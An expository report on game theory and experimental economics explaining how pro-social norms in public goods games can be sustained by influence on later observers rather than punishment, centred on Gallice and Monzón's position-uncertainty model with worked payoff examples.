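# Pro-social norms sustained by influence on observers instead of punishment

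## Social dilemmas, norms and sanctions

A pro-social norm is a rule of behaviour that benefits other people but requires some sacrifice from whoever follows it, such as carrying litter to a distant bin or paying a fare that no inspector will check. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have long asked why people keep such norms when they would gain by breaking them, and a common answer is that others punish violations. A smaller body of work explains it by influence on observers. A few people who have yet to choose see what someone does and adjust their own behaviour, others see them in turn, and one act may change enough later acts to make up for the original sacrifice. Both explanations draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

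### Two games in which defection pays

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard example with many people is the public goods game, in which each of n players decides whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r, called the return from contributions, and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. Players who pay are said to cooperate, or contribute, and those who keep their money are said to defect, or free-ride.

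*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) illustrates the game with ten players and r = 2.5. A player who contributes 1 adds 2.5 to the pool and gets back a tenth of that, 0.25, so she loses 0.75. The other nine players gain 0.25 each, or 2.25 in total.

| Others who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
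| 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

Defection pays 0.75 more in every row, so she does not need to guess what the others will do. If ten players all reason this way, each ends with 0 when they could have had 1.50. The dilemma needs r to lie between 1 and n. If r were below 1, a contribution would shrink the group's total wealth. If r were above n, the contributor's own share, r/n, would exceed what she paid in, and she would contribute out of self-interest.

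With two players the same structure is the prisoner's dilemma. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, describe it as an exchange of favours, with the following payoffs (Row's first):

| | Column does the favour | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Row does the favour | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column does the favour, Row gets 5 by refusing and 3 by returning it. If Column refuses, Row gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Refusal is better either way, which is what game theorists mean when they call a choice dominant. Column reasons identically, and both get 1. (Writers on the subject call this payoff of 1 the "punishment" payoff, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* does. The label is unfortunate here, since nobody in the game punishes anyone.)

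Both arguments compare a player's two options while holding everyone else's choices fixed. That is the right comparison when everyone chooses at the same moment and the game ends there, because her choice cannot then affect what the others do.

### Equilibrium, and plans for what should not happen

A player's strategy specifies what she would do in every situation that the game could put her in. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In the single-round public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium because any of the ten players could raise her payoff from 1.50 to 2.25 by keeping her money. An equilibrium may still be worse for everyone than some other outcome.

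When players move in turn, the definition of equilibrium also admits plans that nobody would carry out. Suppose Ann decides whether to pay 1 towards a repair in the flat she shares with Ben. Ben has told her that if she refuses, he will break the boiler, which would cost each of them 3. If she believes him, she pays. The two plans then form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing plans alone. Ann would lose 3 instead of 1 if she refused, and Ben's threat costs him nothing as long as he doesn't have to act on it. But if Ann refused anyway, the threat would already have failed, and Ben would do better to leave the boiler alone than to lose 3 by breaking it.

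Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a stricter criterion that rules out Ben's plan. In a sequential equilibrium, every decision must be part of a best plan for the rest of the game, even at points the game reaches only if someone departs from their strategy. A player at such a point may not know exactly how the game got there, so the equilibrium must also specify what she believes happened, and her plan must be best given that belief.

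The stricter criterion matters a good deal for cooperation that rests on being seen. Under the trigger rule, people cooperate unless they have seen a defection. While everyone follows the rule, nobody sees a defection, so the second half of the rule, like Ben's threat, is never carried out. It is credible only if a person who did see a defection would be better off defecting herself, which can depend on things she cannot see. Gallice and Monzón, who adopt Kreps and Wilson's concept, describe three players who move one after another, each seeing only the act just before her own. A player who sees a defection may be second, behind a lone defector, or third, behind either two defectors or a contributor and then a defector. One person will see what she does next if she is second, but nobody will if she is third.

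### What makes a rule a norm

Bicchieri (1990), in *Norms of Cooperation*, defines a social norm by what people prefer and expect. Almost everyone in a population prefers to conform if almost everyone else does, and almost everyone believes that almost everyone else conforms. In her example, she wears proper shoes instead of sneakers to a dinner party because she expects the other guests to wear proper shoes and prefers to do the same if they do. She treats the fear that they might look down on sneakers as a separate, secondary reason.

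Her 2006 version of the account adds a belief about what others think is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, a person prefers to conform if she believes that enough people conform and that enough people expect her to. She may also believe that they will sanction her if she does not, but the definition does not require this belief.

Bendor and Swistak follow the sociologist George Homans in counting a behavioural rule as a norm only if there are penalties for breaking it. They say that a rule whose violation is never punished is "completely discretionary and has no binding force". They reserve the term "social norm" for norms that third parties enforce, so that C punishes A for what A did to B.

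The two definitions differ on a community in which everybody contributes, everybody would stop if the others stopped, and nobody ever does anything to a person who fails to contribute. This community has a norm under Bicchieri's 1990 conditions but not under Bendor and Swistak's definition.

Bicchieri mainly argues that a norm cannot consist in disapproval, because disapproval presupposes a norm. A lone liar who enters a community of truth-tellers will meet hostility, but if a large group of liars moves in, the norm of truth-telling will probably die, because its strength came from nearly everyone following it. She also argues that fear of sanctions does not distinguish a norm from an enforced ban on smoking in public areas, which gives people a reason to comply whatever others do. *Social Norms* adds that anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions, and that people often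 follow norms when they are completely anonymous.

Many things can count as enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes disapproving body language, gossip and ostracism along with physical violence. If a disapproving look is a sanction, norms that nobody ever enforces must be rare, and Bendor and Swistak's definition excludes less than it first appears to. Anonymous compliance is hard to explain if sanctions are the only motive. It is just as hard to explain by influence on observers, since an unseen act can't influence anyone.

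From here on, "norm" means a rule that most people in a group follow, and prefer to follow provided they expect most others to do so. These are the two conditions Bicchieri gave in 1990. The definition leaves out punishment, because including it would settle by definition whether a norm can last without it. It also doesn't require people to think that conforming is right, because a self-interested player may have no view on that.

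Bicchieri explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by a change in the players' preferences. Once a norm of cooperation exists, a player with the right expectations ranks exploiting a cooperator third among the four outcomes instead of first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. This plausibly describes people who have come to care about the norm, but it gives someone who still counts only her own payoff no reason to cooperate.

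### Punishment, observers and conditional cooperators

Punishment means a response aimed at a particular wrongdoer that leaves that person worse off. It may also leave the punisher worse off. Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* starts from the idea that cooperators may be willing to punish free riders even when they themselves lose by doing so.

A response counts as punishment only if it is aimed at someone. Suppose that one player in the ten-person game defects, and a second player who saw it keeps her own money as a result. The defector loses 0.25, but so does each of the eight other players, who did nothing wrong. The second player has stopped contributing, but she has not punished anybody. This distinction is harder to draw in a two-person game, where a refusal to cooperate can only affect one other person. The entry on social norms in the Stanford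 Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for sanction-based theories that take the repeated prisoner's dilemma as their model. Defection has to serve as both the offence and the penalty, and an observer cannot tell which it is from behaviour alone.

An observer is someone who sees an act before choosing her own, so a passer-by who will never face the choice does not count. Observers matter in Bicchieri's example of a clean beach. A few people drop rubbish there, and newcomers copy them because walking to a distant bin seems futile once the beach is dirty.

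A conditional cooperator is someone who prefers to cooperate if enough others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for such people directly. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens. Each student filled in a table showing how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. After the other three had contributed, one randomly chosen member of each group contributed the amount her table listed for their average.

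Half of the students, 22, were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero in every entry. Six raised their contributions until the others' reached about the halfway point, then lowered them. The sample is small, but the design rules out matching the others' contributions in the hope of a later return, because the students played only once and the person whose table counted moved last. Most conditional cooperators favoured themselves somewhat. Only four matched the others exactly, and just 11.9% of the entries in this group were above the others' average.

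If many people cooperate only when others do, their beliefs about others matter, and these beliefs seem too pessimistic. SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), a Frankfurt research institute's announcement of a study in *Science*, draws on over 101,000 survey participants in 125 countries. It reports that 69% would cooperate with a stranger, while participants on average expected only 47% of their fellow citizens to do so. When people learned that others shared their concern for the common good, their willingness to cooperate rose modestly. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives national cooperation rates from 28% to 92%. In the choice participants faced, cooperating meant giving up money, and a climate charity received a donation only if both partners cooperated. Unlike in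 a public goods game, nobody could enjoy the donation while leaving the partner to pay for it. This difference probably matters, so the 69% should not be read as the share of people who would contribute where free-riding is possible.

Even a selfish person may have a reason to contribute if some conditional cooperators see her act before they choose. Fischbacher and colleagues note this in passing about the three students who moved first in each group. But if one of those students contributed three extra tokens, she would lose 1.8 after her own return and raise the average of the three by only one token. A last mover who matched the average exactly would then add one token, worth 0.4 to the first mover, which is far less than she lost. In the ten-player game, a contributor would have to bring about three further contributions, worth 0.25 each to her, just to recover her 0.75. If nobody punishes,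 what could make cooperation worth its cost to someone whom only a few others see?

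## How much later behaviour one observed act changes

If only one or two people see a player contribute in the ten-player game, their contributions alone cannot make up her loss. But those people have observers too. If Ben contributes because he saw Ann contribute, and Carla contributes because she saw Ben, Ann gets 0.25 from each of their contributions, even if Carla has never heard of her.

### Direct and total influence

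Suppose k people see an act before they choose their own, and seeing cooperation instead of defection raises each person's probability of cooperating by p. The act's direct influence is w = kp, the expected number of observers' acts that it changes. Five observers who each become 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate give w = 0.5, and so does a single observer who becomes 50 points more likely. The number of observers can be large. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, point out that thousands of passers-by might see a stranger stop to help one stranded motorist.

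Each changed act has observers of its own. If they respond as strongly as the first observers did, the w changed acts change w² further acts, those change w³, and so on. Total influence is the sum:

w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w), for w below 1.

If S is the sum, the terms after the first add up to wS, so S = w + wS and therefore S = w/(1 − w).

| Direct influence (w) | Total influence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
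| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.97 | 32.3 |

Total influence barely exceeds direct influence when w is small, but it rises steeply as w approaches 1. People who saw the original act account for half of the changed acts at w = 0.5 and only 3% at w = 0.97. If w reaches 1, only the number of people left to act limits total influence. Few people can have that much influence, though, because an observer who responds to many others can respond only a little to each.

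This sum is an illustration made for this report, although two of the models below contain similar sums. It assumes that every act is equally influential, that the chain never ends, and that influence passes undiminished from one observer to the next. The last assumption is doubtful. Tsvetkova and Macy describe earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether generosity spreads beyond the people directly involved. If it stops at the first observers, total influence is w. Influence can also be negative. In their own experiment, observing help sometimes made people less willing to give it, especially those who had received none, perhaps because they concluded that nobody needed their help. With w = −0.2, total influence is about −0.17, so a visible good deed slightly reduces the number of later ones.

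### What a self-interested contributor needs

In the public goods game, every contribution returns r/n to each player, whoever makes it. Counting her own, a contributor can expect to bring about 1 + w/(1 − w) contributions, which simplifies to 1/(1 − w). Contributing therefore pays if

(r/n)/(1 − w) ≥ 1, or equivalently w ≥ 1 − r/n.

In the ten-player game with r = 2.5, w must reach 0.75 to produce the three further contributions a contributor needs to break even. With n = 100 and r = 3, each contribution returns only 0.03, and w must reach 0.97. If each player has one observer, every observer in the chain must be 97 percentage points more likely to contribute after seeing a contribution than after seeing a defection.

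Even w = 0.97 is too low for a player to recover her contribution if the chain ends. Gallice and Monzón's proofs include the sum for n players who each see only the person before them. The player in position t can expect to bring about [1 − w^(n−t+1)]/(1 − w) contributions, including her own, so the last player brings about only hers. For w = 0.97, the first of a hundred players gets back 0.95 of the 1 she contributes. A player with fifty people after her gets back 0.79, and one with ten after her gets back 0.28.

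In small groups, a much lower w is enough. With the payoffs of the Zurich experiment, where four people each received 0.4 for every token contributed, w must reach 0.6 in an endless chain and about 0.69 for a first mover with three people after her. Cartwright and Patel (2010), in *Imitation and the incentive to contribute early in a sequential public good game*, similarly find that someone early enough in the sequence wants to contribute if she thinks imitation sufficiently likely, and that a larger group weakens her incentive. They also find that the share of imitators in experiments is high enough to make an early contribution worthwhile. Her incentive is the same whether the imitators act from reciprocity or conformity.

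A person deciding whether to cooperate acts on the influence she believes she has. Huberman and Glance's *Beliefs and Cooperation* models an ongoing group whose members act on such beliefs. They expect cooperation to encourage cooperation and defection to encourage defection, but less so in larger groups. Suppose that each contributor gives up 1 unit to produce a benefit of 2.5 units for the group to share, and that members look about 50 periods ahead. If they expect others to imitate them in proportion to how many already cooperate, cooperation cannot last in a group of more than 77. Huberman and Glance justify these beliefs partly by an experimental finding about voting, that many people treat their own choice as a sign of what others will choose even when neither causes the other. Someone could therefore cooperate because she expects to influence others, even if she has no such influence.

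### Adding some concern for others

The figure of 0.97 applies to a person who gives no weight at all to anyone else. Suppose instead that an act costs her c and gives others b in total, and that she gives weight a to other people's welfare, so that a gain of 1 to somebody else is worth a to her. Her own act is then worth −c + ab. Each later act that she brings about also gives b, but it costs the person who does it c, and she counts that cost at the same weight. It is worth a(b − c) to her. She cooperates if

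−c + ab + a(b − c)w/(1 − w) ≥ 0.

Take b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.2. Her own act is worth −0.4 to her, because she loses 1 and values the others' gain at 0.6. Each later act is worth 0.4 to her. To break even, she must prompt one later act on average, which requires w = 0.5, or five observers each moved by 0.1. If nobody saw her, she would cooperate only if a were at least 1/3. With the same observers but no concern for others, she would not cooperate, because in this example none of the benefit comes back to her.

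| Weight on others' welfare (a) | Direct influence needed (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1/3 | 0 |

Modest concern for others and modest influence can together make contributing worthwhile when neither would alone. The hundred-player game is nearly the same case, since a contribution there costs the contributor 0.97 after her own return and gives the other ninety-nine people 2.97 in total. Raising a, her concern for others, from 0 to 0.2 cuts the influence she needs from 0.97 to a little under 0.5.

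Whether a weight of 0.2 is modest depends on how people add up small benefits. The formula counts a benefit of 0.03 to each of ninety-nine strangers the same as a benefit of 2.97 to one person. But someone who would gladly give up 1 so that a friend could have 3 may care very little about giving ninety-nine people a benefit they would hardly notice. Her effective weight in a large group would then be much lower.

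### Why an observer would follow

All of this takes p as given. An observer might follow because she wants to influence her own observers, because the act gives her information, because she is a conditional cooperator, or out of conformity. A good test of each motive is whether it would lead the last person in a chain, whom nobody observes, to follow. If she will not, the person before her has no influence and may not follow either, and the same can happen to each person further back in the chain.

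Nobody contributes if all players are self-interested, would contribute only to influence others, and know their positions. The last player keeps her money whatever she has seen. The second-to-last cannot change that, so she keeps hers too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier player. In the ten-player game, the eighth, ninth and tenth players would free-ride even if everyone after them copied them, because at most two people remain to do so. The seventh would just break even with three followers, but she cannot count on any because the last three will free-ride. Gallice and Monzón answer that a player who does not know her position cannot tell that she is last. Some people seem to reason this way. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) classifies about 30% of its experimental subjects as the type Gallice and Monzón describe, and a majority as free riders.

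Cooperation can continue even when everyone knows who will act last, if later actors know less than the first. *When Do We Learn to Cooperate?* (Best, 2011) illustrates this with islanders who each inherit a stretch of beach and choose how to use it. A large hotel earns its owner the most but harms everyone else. A small eco-resort earns somewhat less and harms nobody, and fishing is the worst choice. Only the chief's son, who chooses first, knows which option is which, and the others copy him for fear of picking the worst one. He builds the eco-resort because a coast full of hotels would cost him more than he would gain by owning a hotel instead of an eco-resort.

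In Best's full model, a fixed share of players know the payoffs, and nobody knows when the next informed player will come. An informed player's followers are the uninformed players who act before the next informed one. If 10% of the population are informed, she can expect up to nine followers, which is the total influence for w = 0.9. She cooperates if the harm those followers would do her by defecting exceeds what she would gain by defecting herself. An informed player who acts last always defects, while an uninformed last player still copies, because she needs guidance whether or not anybody is watching. So near the end, though, she may well copy defection. In a large population these late defectors are a tiny share, so almost everyone cooperates. But nobody cooperates if too many people are informed, because each informed player then has too few followers.

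Best's result depends on observers not knowing how to free-ride. In an ordinary public goods game everyone knows how, so the act has to carry information about something else, such as how much the public good is worth. Best cites a model by Benjamin Hermalin in which a leader who knows the good's worth contributes generously to convince the others of it.

People also seem to learn from acts that contain no new information. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) gave participants in two settings the same data, and in one setting also showed them other people's past actions. Participants who saw those actions chose the best option more often. This may not help cooperation, because the best option for an individual in a social dilemma is to defect, and people who are quick to imitate success may learn to free-ride.

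People cooperate conditionally even without observers. In the Zurich experiment, the person whose table counted moved last, and half of the students still gave more when the others gave more. It is less clear why they did so. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, used a similar game and varied the source of the average that participants responded to. In one version, the other group members chose their own contributions. In another, they had to contribute whatever three outsiders had chosen, and in a third, a computer picked their contributions at random. In the fourth, the average was of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution.

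Contributions rose with the average even in that final version. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion, anchoring on whatever number is in view, and other residual causes. Dislike of unequal payoffs accounts for a quarter and conformity for a tenth. Reciprocity, meaning kindness in response to others' kind intentions, accounts for almost nothing. When they compared separate groups of participants, the residual share was 59%, or 45% among people who showed they understood the instructions well. They report that *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (Bardsley and Sausgruber, 2005) attributed two thirds of the effect to reciprocity and one third to conformity, but did not separate out inequality or confusion.

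A confused observer also follows the others' example, even when she moves last. She will presumably stop once she understands the game, so laboratory estimates of p may overstate how strongly experienced people respond. Dislike of inequality is a more lasting motive. If everyone else has contributed, it gives the last person a reason to contribute even when no one will see her, because she would otherwise end up ahead of them.

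Some last movers even give up money in response to a low contribution. In the two-person experiment in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), when the first mover gave little, second movers sometimes gave less than would have earned them the most. This led first movers to give more than they otherwise would have. With only two people, however, the only other person this hurts is the one who provoked it, which makes it punishment.

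People who simply conform will also do so in last place, because they need no reason beyond what others do. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports that 55–70% of participants in its baseline experiments followed an arbitrary rule even though doing so was costly. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes such behaviour to a sincere belief that rules are legitimate and a desire to meet other people's expectations.

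A person who follows a rule regardless of what she has seen will still contribute when she moves last, but earlier contributions did not cause her to, so her p is zero. Someone who wants to meet expectations can be influenced if what she sees changes her view of what others expect.

How much one act changes a conformist's behaviour also depends on how many acts she takes into account. *Social Norms and Social Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2023) models people who want to do the right thing but also to stay close to the population's average behaviour. It assumes a population so large that no single act affects the average, so nobody has any influence even though everyone conforms. Conformity can give a person a reason to cooperate only if her observers each take just a few people into account.

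### One defection under two rules

An observer's motive for following others does not determine how strongly they respond. Under the trigger rule, people cooperate unless they have seen a defection, which is the strongest possible response. If each person sees only the person before them, a single defection leads every later person to defect in turn. Direct influence is 1, and the first of a hundred people determines what the other ninety-nine do.

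Under the copying rule, a person's probability of cooperating rises in proportion to the share of cooperative acts she has seen. Suppose she sees five earlier acts and is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if all five were cooperative than if none were. Each act then moves her by 10 points. Five later people see that act, so w is 0.5. If everyone saw twenty acts instead, each act would have twenty observers and move each of them by 2.5 points, so w would still be 0.5. A defection early in a long chain changes about one later act in total, compared with ninety-nine under the trigger rule.

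The self-interested contributor in the hundred-player game therefore needs observers who follow the trigger rule almost exactly, but loose copying is enough for a contributor who gives others' welfare a weight of 0.2.

The trigger rule's great influence is also easily lost. If people see two or more earlier acts and one of them is already a defection, the next person's contribution usually changes nothing, because her observers will see that defection too. Under the copying rule, a contribution has as much influence in a group of defectors as in a group of cooperators. Huberman and Glance's "bandwagon" expectations fall between the two, since members believe their influence grows with the share who cooperate. In a group of 40 with the benefits and costs given earlier, a member with these expectations cooperates only if she sees more than half of the group cooperating.

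Experiments suggest that people copy bad examples more readily than good ones. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) confirms earlier findings that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) found that participants who did not feel close to their peers copied violations but not compliance, so compliance quickly eroded. Participants who felt close to their peers copied both, and the erosion stopped. Even when people copy only violations, a contributor has some influence, because defecting would have led others to defect. But once defection has spread among such people, she cannot restore cooperation by setting a good example.

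## Contributing so that later players contribute: Gallice and Monzón's model

Observers who follow the trigger rule give a contributor the most influence she could have, but self-interested people will follow it only if each of them gains by doing so. Gallice and Monzón describe a setting in which each of them does gain. A finite number of players each act once, care only about their own payoffs, and cannot punish anyone. Economists usually explain cooperation among self-interested people by assuming that they meet repeatedly with no fixed end. Here a single round is enough, provided that players do not know how many people have acted before them.

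### Why moving in turn is not enough

Letting people see earlier contributions can reduce what they give. In a 1994 model by the economist Hal Varian, two people decide in turn how much to pay towards a public good, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Suppose Ann would pay for ten street lamps if she were alone, and Ben would pay for eight. If they choose at the same time, Ann pays for ten and Ben for none. If Ann chooses first, she can pay for none and leave Ben to pay for eight, which she will prefer unless she values the lamps much more than he does. Each of the first eight lamps she bought would replace one of his, so her direct influence over that range is −1.

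In Varian's model, total contributions are never higher when people move in turn than when they move simultaneously. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested the model and also found lower contributions when people moved in turn, although Gallice and Monzón cite the same experiment as a sign that moving in turn may increase contributions.

In the public goods game, an early contribution does not make a later one less useful, because each contribution returns r/n to everyone however many others there are. The difficulty is that late players have too few people after them. Suppose that in the ten-player game with r = 2.5, everyone else follows the trigger rule and nobody has defected so far. If a player contributes, all ten contribute and she gets 1.50. If she defects, nobody after her contributes, and she gets 0.25 for each person who went before her.

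| Her position | Payoff if she contributes | Payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The first six players do better by contributing, and the last three do better by defecting. If all players know their positions, cooperation therefore breaks down, starting with the last player and working backward.

### The game

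In Gallice and Monzón's version, the n players move in a random order, with every order equally likely. On her turn, a player sees how many of her m immediate predecessors contributed, but not which ones, and then contributes 1 or nothing. Players know n, r and m, but nobody tells them their positions, a condition called position uncertainty.

Players who see fewer than m earlier acts can still work out their position. If m is 3, a player who sees none must be first, and a player who sees two must be third. A player who sees m acts knows only that at least m people have gone before her.

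Gallice and Monzón make the choice all-or-nothing for simplicity. If players could instead choose from a list of amounts, everyone giving the largest amount would still be an equilibrium.

### When contributing pays

Suppose that everyone follows the trigger rule and a player sees m contributors. She infers that everyone before her contributed. If she contributes too, so will everyone after her, and she gets the payoff from full contribution:

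r − 1.

If she defects from position t, the t − 1 people before her have contributed and nobody after her will. She gets

(r/n)(t − 1).

She does not know t, but she is equally likely to be in any position from m + 1 to n. Her average position is (n + m + 1)/2, so on average (n + m − 1)/2 people have gone before her. Contributing pays if

r − 1 ≥ (r/n)(n + m − 1)/2.

Multiplying both sides by 2n and gathering the terms in r gives r(n − m + 1) ≥ 2n, which is the same as

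r ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

The first m players know their positions, but no separate condition is needed for them to contribute. They have fewer contributions to free-ride on and more people still to influence, so they gain even more by contributing than later players do.

For m = 1, the threshold is 2 for any group size. A player who expects to be about halfway along the line expects about half of all contributions to depend on hers. If n/2 contributions each return r/n to her, she receives r/2, which covers her own contribution of 1 if r is at least 2. In the game with a hundred players and r = 3, she expects 49 people to follow her. Their contributions and her own return 0.03 each, or 1.50 in total. With a direct influence of 0.97 that fades along the chain, she had little prospect of recovering her contribution in the same game.

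With ten players, the threshold depends on m as follows.

| Earlier acts she sees (m) | Positions she may be in | Average number before her | Lowest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 | 6 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 6 to 10 | 7 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

At r = 2.5, a player who sees one contributor (m = 1) expects 1.25 from defecting and 1.50 from contributing, so she contributes. If she sees three contributors (m = 3), she expects 1.50 either way. If she sees five (m = 5), she expects 1.75 from defecting and still 1.50 from contributing, so cooperation fails. With m = 9, cooperation fails at any r that leaves the game a social dilemma, because the only player who sees nine earlier acts knows that she is last.

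Seeing more contributors makes a player less willing to contribute because she infers that she is further along. She learns nothing new about how the others behave, since she already expects them all to contribute. But if m were 0, nobody's act could affect anyone else's, so everyone would defect, just as if they chose simultaneously. Cooperation is easiest at m = 1, when each act has an observer and observers learn as little as possible about their positions. In a large group, seeing a few more acts raises the threshold only slightly. With a hundred players and m = 5, it is 2.08.

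In the ten-player game with r = 2.5 and m = 1, the last three players contribute against their own interests because they can't tell how late in the sequence they are.

### What a player does after seeing a defection

All of this assumes that after one defection, every later player defects. The trigger rule might not be credible, like Ben's threat to break the boiler, because a player who sees a defection might prefer to contribute in order to get later players contributing again.

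When m is 2 or more, she believes she cannot get later players to contribute again. Suppose m = 2 and both people she sees defected. The next player will also see the second defection and will defect whatever she does. Contributing would cost her 1 and return only r/n.

If she sees one defection and one contribution, she could restart cooperation by contributing only if the earlier player defected, because a defection by the player just before her will still be in the next player's sample. She sees only the total, so she has to judge who is more likely to have defected. If it was the earlier player, two people must have broken the rule, because the player just before her saw that defection and contributed anyway. A defection by the player just before her requires only one person to have broken it. Gallice and Monzón determine her belief by assuming that players occasionally break the rule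 by mistake, then letting the chance of a mistake shrink to zero. If each player made a mistake 1% of the time, the history with one mistake would be 99 times as likely as the one with two, and the ratio grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. She therefore concludes that the player just before her defected, and defects herself.

This argument relies on the player not seeing the order of the acts. If she saw a defection followed by a contribution, she would know that she could restart cooperation, and she would want to if r were high enough.

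When m = 1, a player can always restart cooperation, because the next player will see only her act. Whether she wants to depends on how many players are left. Seeing a defection suggests that she is late in the line, because with more people before her, more of them could have started the defection. With ten players, her contribution would lead to 3.67 contributions on average, including her own. A player who had just seen a contribution would expect 5. At r = 2.5, the 3.67 contributions return 0.92 to her, so she defects as the rule requires. At r = 3, they return 1.10, and she would rather contribute.

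The change comes at r = 3 − 3/(n + 1), or 2.73 for ten players. Above this value, the trigger rule is self-defeating. If the next player always responds to a defection by contributing, defecting does not reduce later contributions, so players no longer gain by contributing.

Gallice and Monzón solve this with partial forgiveness. A player who sees a contribution contributes, and a player who sees a defection contributes with probability γ. This lowers direct influence from 1 to 1 − γ. A player who sees a defection has less reason to repair it, because someone after her may do so anyway. At the right value of γ, she is indifferent between contributing and defecting, so she is willing to randomize. For ten players, γ is about 0.07 at r = 3 and about 0.41 at r = 5. A player who sees a contribution still prefers to contribute, because she is probably earlier in the line, with more people after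 her.

If everyone follows this rule, nobody defects and nobody has to forgive. But the rule is demanding, because the equilibrium depends on an indifferent player forgiving 7% of the time, and she has no particular reason to choose that rate over never or always forgiving.

Forgiveness becomes unnecessary when several people act at once. Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta (2022), in *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty*, consider a crowdfunding page that periodically updates its total. Donors who arrive between two updates form a batch. They see the previous batch's total contribution and choose independently. If someone in the previous batch defected, a single donor cannot restore full contribution, because the others in her batch have seen the same total and will defect. The plain trigger rule therefore remains credible at m = 1 however high r is. For high enough r, at least two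 equilibria with forgiveness also exist.

Anwar and colleagues give r ≥ 2 as sufficient for the plain rule, but this appears too low, because a defector also profits from the contributions of the others in her batch, who cannot react in time. If ten players move in five pairs, she has on average five contributors before her and one beside her, so r must be at least 2.5. Anwar, Bruno and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient public good provision between and within groups*, likewise conclude that self-interested players can cooperate fully within groups as well as between them.

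### Why nobody contributes below the threshold

Some other rule might conceivably sustain cooperation at a lower r, perhaps by forgiving more or by asking only some players to contribute. Gallice and Monzón prove that none can. Their proof starts from the most that any rule could offer a contributor, which is that every later contribution depends on hers. Even then, contributing pays only if

(r/n)(1 + number of later contributors) ≥ 1,

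so she must expect at least n/r − 1 people after her to contribute.

Suppose that k players beyond the first m contribute. The last has no contributors after her, the one before has one, and so on up to the earliest, who has k − 1, so the average is (k − 1)/2. Since k is at most n − m, this average is at most (n − m − 1)/2. When r is below the threshold, that is less than the n/r − 1 later contributors that each contributor needs. Players' expectations are correct on average in equilibrium, so these contributors cannot all expect as many as they need. Therefore, no player beyond the first m contributes. The player in position m knows her position and has nobody left to influence, so she defects, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to the first.

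For example, with ten players, m = 1 and r = 1.9, a contributor needs an average of 4.26 contributors after her. Even if all nine players from the second onwards contributed, they would have an average of only 4 contributors after them.

At or above the threshold, full contribution is possible, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. Gallice and Monzón note that public goods experiments have typically used values of r between 1.6 and 4, a range that includes values below and above 2. They suggest that a charity whose r is too low could match part of each gift. If r is 1.6, adding 25 cents to every dollar given would raise the return on a contribution to 2.

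### Players with some idea of their position

People waiting to contribute usually have some idea of how far along they are. Gallice and Monzón give each player a signal that names her true position with probability λ and otherwise names one of the other positions at random. The hardest player to persuade is one who sees a full sample of contributors and whose signal says that she is last. For m of 2 or more, the trigger rule is an equilibrium only if she too prefers to contribute, which requires

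r ≥ 2n / [2 + (n − 1 − m)(n − m)/((n − 1)/(1 − λ) − m)].

With ten players who each see three earlier acts, the threshold is still 2.5 if the signal carries no information. If the signal is right half the time, a player who hears that she is last can also rule out the first three positions, which raises her chance of being last to 0.6. She expects 7.6 people to have contributed already, and r must be at least 4.17 to stop her from defecting. At λ = 0.9, r must be at least 8.06. For any λ below 1, some r below n is high enough, but with a return of 8 in a group of ten, each contributor gets back 0.8 of what she pays in before she has influenced anyone, so there is hardly a dilemma.

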